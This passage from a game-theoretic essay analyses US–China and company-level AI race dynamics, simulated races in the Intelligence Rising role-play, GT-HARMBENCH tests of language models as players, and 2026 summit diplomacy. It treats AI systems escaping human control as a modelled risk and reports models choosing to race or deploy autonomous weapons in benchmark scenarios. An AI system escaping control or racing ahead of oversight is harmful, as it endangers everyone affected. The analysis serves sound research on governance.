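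Two leading states can use their lead over a third party to slow down. If the third party is eight months behind and races at full speed, the leaders will keep their lead for eight months if they stop completely, or for 16 if they go at half speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a single leader facing enough danger slows down even if the follower never does. Two states could act together like that leader, but once the third party catches up, falling behind it would make them no safer. They would then need it to join them or have to race again.

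The leaders could also use the time to make the third party less likely to race. They could limit its supply of advanced chips, deny it access to their models or offer it a share of the benefits for joining. In the RAND example, if the third party had a 50% chance of racing, the leaders would race and get a payoff of 30 each. If these measures cut that chance to 30%, the leaders could hold back and expect 45 each, a gain of 15 before subtracting whatever they gave up to carry out the measures.

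Sharing that cost creates another game between the leaders, since each would like the other to lose the chip sales or anger the third country. They might also disagree about whom to restrict, because a developer that one considers a threat may be the other's ally. The third country has little reason to accept an agreement that freezes its position behind two stronger states, unless it fears losing control of AI as much as the leaders do.

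### Is a state one player?

A government can promise restraint, but companies do most of the development. Suppose a country has several leading companies, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying an order to slow down. With three companies, the chance that all of them obey is 86%. With eight, it is 66%, just below the critical trust in the RAND example, so a foreign government could believe the promise is sincere and still have reason to race.

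Domestic competition can also reduce the time a leading country has for safety work. A single national project with a year's lead over China could use most of that year for safety, but a company with an American rival two months behind can use much less time before the rival overtakes it. Armstrong and colleagues' model uses the same level of enmity between every pair of teams. This probably overstates the problem, since two American companies presumably fear each other's success less than they fear China's.

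*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes competition between states and between companies in 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI. Players represented the American and Chinese governments and individual companies. The companies generally raced one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Yet players typically formed national blocs, with companies siding with their own country. Cooperation usually required governments to intervene, either by nationalising companies, which was easier in China, or by forming public–private partnerships, which was easier in the United States. These findings are three facilitators' recollections of a game they ran, so they are better evidence of what participants found plausible than of what would happen.

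A government can make its companies act more like one player by binding them all to the same rule. In Gan's model, a common limit on research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% reduces the chance only to 54%, because the companies respond by racing faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

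Politicians also use the rivalry between states to argue against such limits. Lawfare reports that they often cite the race with China as a reason to regulate American companies lightly, and that Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Two-player models do not show the result of light regulation, which may be that American companies are going faster than their government would choose even in a race with China, because each is also trying to beat the others.

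### Copies and new players

Developing a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but copying one takes much less. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Open weights make copying even easier, because people can modify a published model without training one from scratch.

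As well as reducing the value of a lead, copying increases the number of systems that might escape. Suppose that G is 10, F is 20, D is 100 and each system has a 2% chance of ruining everyone. Now suppose that copying halves both G and F, and that as soon as either state races, four other developers copy the result and run their own versions:

| Payoff | No copying | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 8 | −4.6 |
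| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −4.0 | −11.4 |
| Holding back alone (S) | −22 | −19.6 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

A state now gets half the prize and about five times the danger from pushing the frontier forward, so it would rather hold back if its rival did. The critical trust is 64%. But a state will reason this way only if it expects others to copy its model and counts the danger from the copies as a result of its own decision. The table also assumes that the copies fail independently. If they shared flaws, the total danger would be lower.

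If a race is going to happen anyway, copying can make the leader less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with enmity at 0.5, a winner with a lead of 0.4 makes its system 80% safe. If the runner-up halves that lead by copying, the winner's safety falls to 40%. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds that companies are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar, and distillation presumably makes those technologies more similar.

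A developer that can only copy other companies' models adds to the number that could lose control of a model, but it cannot overtake leaders that have stopped. The extent to which China's progress depends on distillation therefore matters for any American decision to slow down. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese development called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American pause would slow the Chinese companies as well. If the others are right, the companies could continue their own research and eventually pass a leader that stayed paused.

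Leaders could make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves. This would limit the number of new players but also hide the leaders' progress from each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so two states that wanted to slow down together would have to show their models to each other's inspectors while keeping them from everyone else.

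## How governments, developers and players of simulated races behave

Every model so far assumes payoffs and derives the states' choices from them. Observers of real governments have to infer the payoffs those governments have in mind from what they do and say. People have also simulated AI races with human players and with language models. All of this is evidence about which game the players think they are in, but most of it is consistent with more than one game.

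### Why a race does not reveal the game

While two states are racing, an observer learns only that each would race against a racing rival. That is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock and a stag hunt without trust. To tell these games apart, the observer would have to see how a state responds when its rival has stopped, or when someone offers both an enforceable halt:

| Game | Would both race? | If the rival verifiably stopped | If offered an enforceable joint halt |
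|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Keeps racing | Accepts |
| Stag hunt | Yes, if trust is low | Stops too | Accepts |
| Deadlock | Yes | Keeps racing | Refuses |
| Chicken | Only if each expects the other to yield | Keeps racing | Accepts, if the alternative is a joint race |

Seeing two states race can be weak evidence about which game they are playing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt are equally likely. Both states always race in the prisoner's dilemma, and they race 80% of the time in the stag hunt because they distrust each other. Seeing them race raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma only from 50% to 56%.

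Suppose one state verifiably stops, and its rival keeps racing 90% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma and 30% of the time in a stag hunt. The stag hunt figure is above zero because even a government that wants to stop may doubt the evidence or react slowly. If the rival keeps racing, the probability that the states are in a prisoner's dilemma rises to 79%, and if it stops too, the probability that they are in a stag hunt rises to 85%.

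Joint restraint is also ambiguous, because the states could be in a harmony game, a stag hunt with enough trust, or a prisoner's dilemma in which each holds back because the other would race in reply.

### Forty-three simulated races

In Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, four teams usually play two governments and two companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy and any one system is unsafe, the outcome is bad for everyone, so the rules resemble the case in which either state's system can ruin both states.

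In the 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. In most games the governments competed through their companies, for example by funding them, and in a large minority they competed directly.

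In only a few games did players agree to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not. Agreements drafted hastily near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons.

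The players' refusal to delay suggests that they did not see the endgame as a harmony game. Teams also cheated secretly on promises they had just made, which is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but also with a stag hunt in which they expected the others to cheat. The facilitators could have learned more by asking each team what it thought the others would do, because a team that expects everyone else to comply and cheats anyway isn't in a stag hunt.

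The attacks came from teams that thought they were about to lose their independence. After seeing this repeatedly, the facilitators concluded that the rivals need to agree in advance that whoever wins will leave the other's government and values alone. Such an agreement would lower F, the loss from falling behind. The facilitators recognise that stopping the winner from breaking its word would take very robust technical and institutional measures.

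The players knew more about AI than most people do. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. If even these players would not delay, officials with less interest in the danger might not either. But the players risked only losing a game, and the game had conditions for winning. They also presumably knew roughly when the session would end, which weakens any threat to punish cheating later.

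The games also provide little evidence about China. Of the in-person games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, and the rest elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore. Players tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but this shows how a mostly Western group imagines Beijing. The frequencies are also rough, because the facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games and described most patterns with words such as "usually" and "often".

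### Language models as players

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, ran a much larger experiment with AI models as the players. They started from a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks and had the language model GPT-5.1 judge which of six simple games each risk could fit, write a scenario for each match and filter out the poor ones. This left 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose quick deployment and Claude 4.5 Opus chose the limits.

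Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, each playing against itself. The table shows how often each model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, as a share of scenarios. That outcome is nearly always joint restraint, though in chicken, outcomes in which only one side gives way sometimes count too.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 490 | 317 | 379 |
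| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to textbook behaviour, usually racing in the prisoner's dilemma and holding back in the stag hunt. But five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. Anyone who took restraint as a sign of a stag hunt would have misread these models. Differences between players explain more of the behaviour than differences between games, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, where scores ranged from 2% to 98%.

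The models' choices also depended on the wording. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories about people getting hurt from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the same payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. This matters for governments mainly if officials ask such models for advice, because adding a payoff table to the question could change the answer.

Cobben and colleagues also tested several ways to improve the results. The most successful, a trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In chicken, however, models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. This fits the earlier argument that reassurance helps in a stag hunt but invites a rival to race in chicken. It also suggests that observers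 could tell the two games apart by watching how a player responds to a believable promise of restraint.

States differ from these models in ways that matter for the result. A model playing itself faces an opponent with the same habits, and when Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by six points on average. Each game was played only once, so no player could retaliate. The scenarios also stated which outcomes were best and worst, while governments have to judge that for themselves. The risks were far less clear before they were written up as scenarios. Those that involved several players fitted three different games on average, and a government that knows only the general danger is in much the same position.

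### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

The American and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 accusing each other of unfair competition. Their first summit of the year was in Beijing in May. Around that time, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful and said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue between the two countries.

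Before the second summit, in Washington in September, Trump argued that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's essay called for slower development and for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. In response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These quotations come from ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story. According to its headline, each country sees the other as the problem.

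Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at their summit that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump on his plans for regulating advanced AI, which were to "leave it exactly where it is."

If Trump means what he says, he thinks p, the chance that a racing state's system escapes control, is close to zero. The United States would then want to race whatever China did, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. But he was also arguing against regulation at home, and a leader in a game of chicken gains by sounding unworried. Xi's remark is consistent with a government that takes the danger seriously, but he gave up nothing by making it, and a government that wanted its rival to slow down might say the same.

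If both leaders are sincere, a worried China would face an unworried United States. In the earlier examples, the worried state joined the race in the LessWrong model but gave way in the game of chicken. So even a sincere statement by Xi would not show whether China intends to hold back.

### The dialogue and the incident line

The September summit produced two almost identical official texts, one from each government. As *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them, the White House and China's State Council both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the State Council wrote "AI". The American text scheduled the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese text "in November". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua,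 also reported the dialogue and the channel.

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the pre-summit meetings to work on the incident channel. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

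The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Mills likewise writes that the summit produced no binding AI agreement.

Both governments continued to express support for the dialogue afterwards. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.

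The published wording does not limit how fast either country develops AI, so the agreement fits all five games. Even two states in a deadlock would want to hear quickly about an escaped system, just as nuclear rivals kept a hotline while they continued to build missiles. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the leaders did not need a formal agreement and only had to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The official texts partly do this, but they do not specify which risks the governments mean or whose systems might cause them.

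The incident line could reveal more once the governments decide what to report. A government that reported a serious failure in one of its own systems would give its rival evidence that both could use, since similar systems may share the same flaw, and would admit that its own p is above zero. An observer will learn much less if the governments report only accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway.

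### Whose AI does each side fear?

In the Associated Press story, Washington accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, and Beijing accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly. These complaints are good evidence of distrust and of a fear of falling behind, but little evidence about whose AI is more likely to escape control. They therefore don't establish that each government fears only the other's systems, as the headline might suggest. That belief, as shown earlier, produces a prisoner's dilemma however frightened the two sides are.

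The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, but they also want the two countries to manage safety together, according to ABC News. These positions could be consistent if a lead gives American companies time to be careful, though the Chinese government may see them as a request that China stay behind permanently.

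Rendall and colleagues go further and doubt that both states are racing, because so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and neither country had yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues also cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims of a Chinese bid for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States.

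The Associated Press describes both the United States and China as seeking a decisive advantage in AI. It reports that American companies are developing the most advanced models with the best chips, while China is trying to get cheaper, open models adopted around the world. China could therefore be competing hard for customers and influence without racing to superintelligence.

This has at least three possible explanations, which suggest different games. Chinese leaders may think superintelligence is too dangerous to rush. They may doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage, in which case G, the gain from racing alone, is small. Or they may want to race but lack the chips. Outsiders can also see only the public record, which a secret programme would barely change, at least until it needed a very large data centre.

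American policy also does not match official talk of a race that must be won. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought second place would be ruinous would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment to catch up. The policy suggests that officials fear defeat less than their speeches imply, unless commercial lobbying is the better explanation.

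Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could bring one about. If China isn't racing now, American officials who insist that the winner will dominate the world could persuade Beijing that holding back is too risky. In a stag hunt, such claims would lower China's trust in American restraint and raise its estimate of F, and either change could be enough to make it race. American officials would then take China's racing as confirmation that they had been right.

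### Observations that would help

A verified halt by one side is the most informative test, but it also carries the greatest risk, because the state that stopped would lose its lead if the game turned out to be a prisoner's dilemma. It could instead send a costly signal of the kind described earlier, such as a verified pause in one large project, and see whether the rival slowed down in return. Anthropic's six-week delay was probably too short for this, and the company cannot promise what its government or its American competitors will do.

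If one state paused and its rival did not, the rival's behavior would be harder to interpret than a matching pause. The rival might doubt the evidence, need longer to change its plans, or be waiting to see whether the pause lasts. A matching pause would be better evidence of a stag hunt, though the rival might also have paused because it was short of chips or money, or to avoid a later penalty.

Governments could learn about a rival's preferences much more easily through negotiations. Offering an enforceable joint halt would help distinguish a deadlock from the other games, because only a state in a deadlock would prefer the race to the halt. A refusal would still be ambiguous, since a state might want the halt but fear that inspectors would learn its secrets. A state that wants strict inspections of its rival and loopholes for itself may be planning to cheat, while one that offers inspectors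 as much access as it asks for probably isn't.

Exporting many more advanced chips to China would be another partial test of whether a chip shortage explains its apparent restraint. The shortage would be a poor explanation if China still put the chips mainly into cheap mass-market products, and a more plausible one if it immediately began training much larger frontier models. The test would be risky for the United States because the exports would strengthen its rival.

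A government's response to its own accidents would show whether it fears its own systems more than falling behind. If an American model caused serious damage and Washington slowed its developers while China kept advancing, that would be evidence that the United States ranks S above P, as in chicken or harmony. If Washington instead tightened security and kept the same pace, it might still fear the danger but think falling behind was worse.

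Any of these answers could also go out of date. In Intelligence Rising, elections that moved the White House from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted trust and existing agreements, because the players changed course when the president changed. A rival that had correctly worked out which game one administration was playing would have to work it out again for the next.
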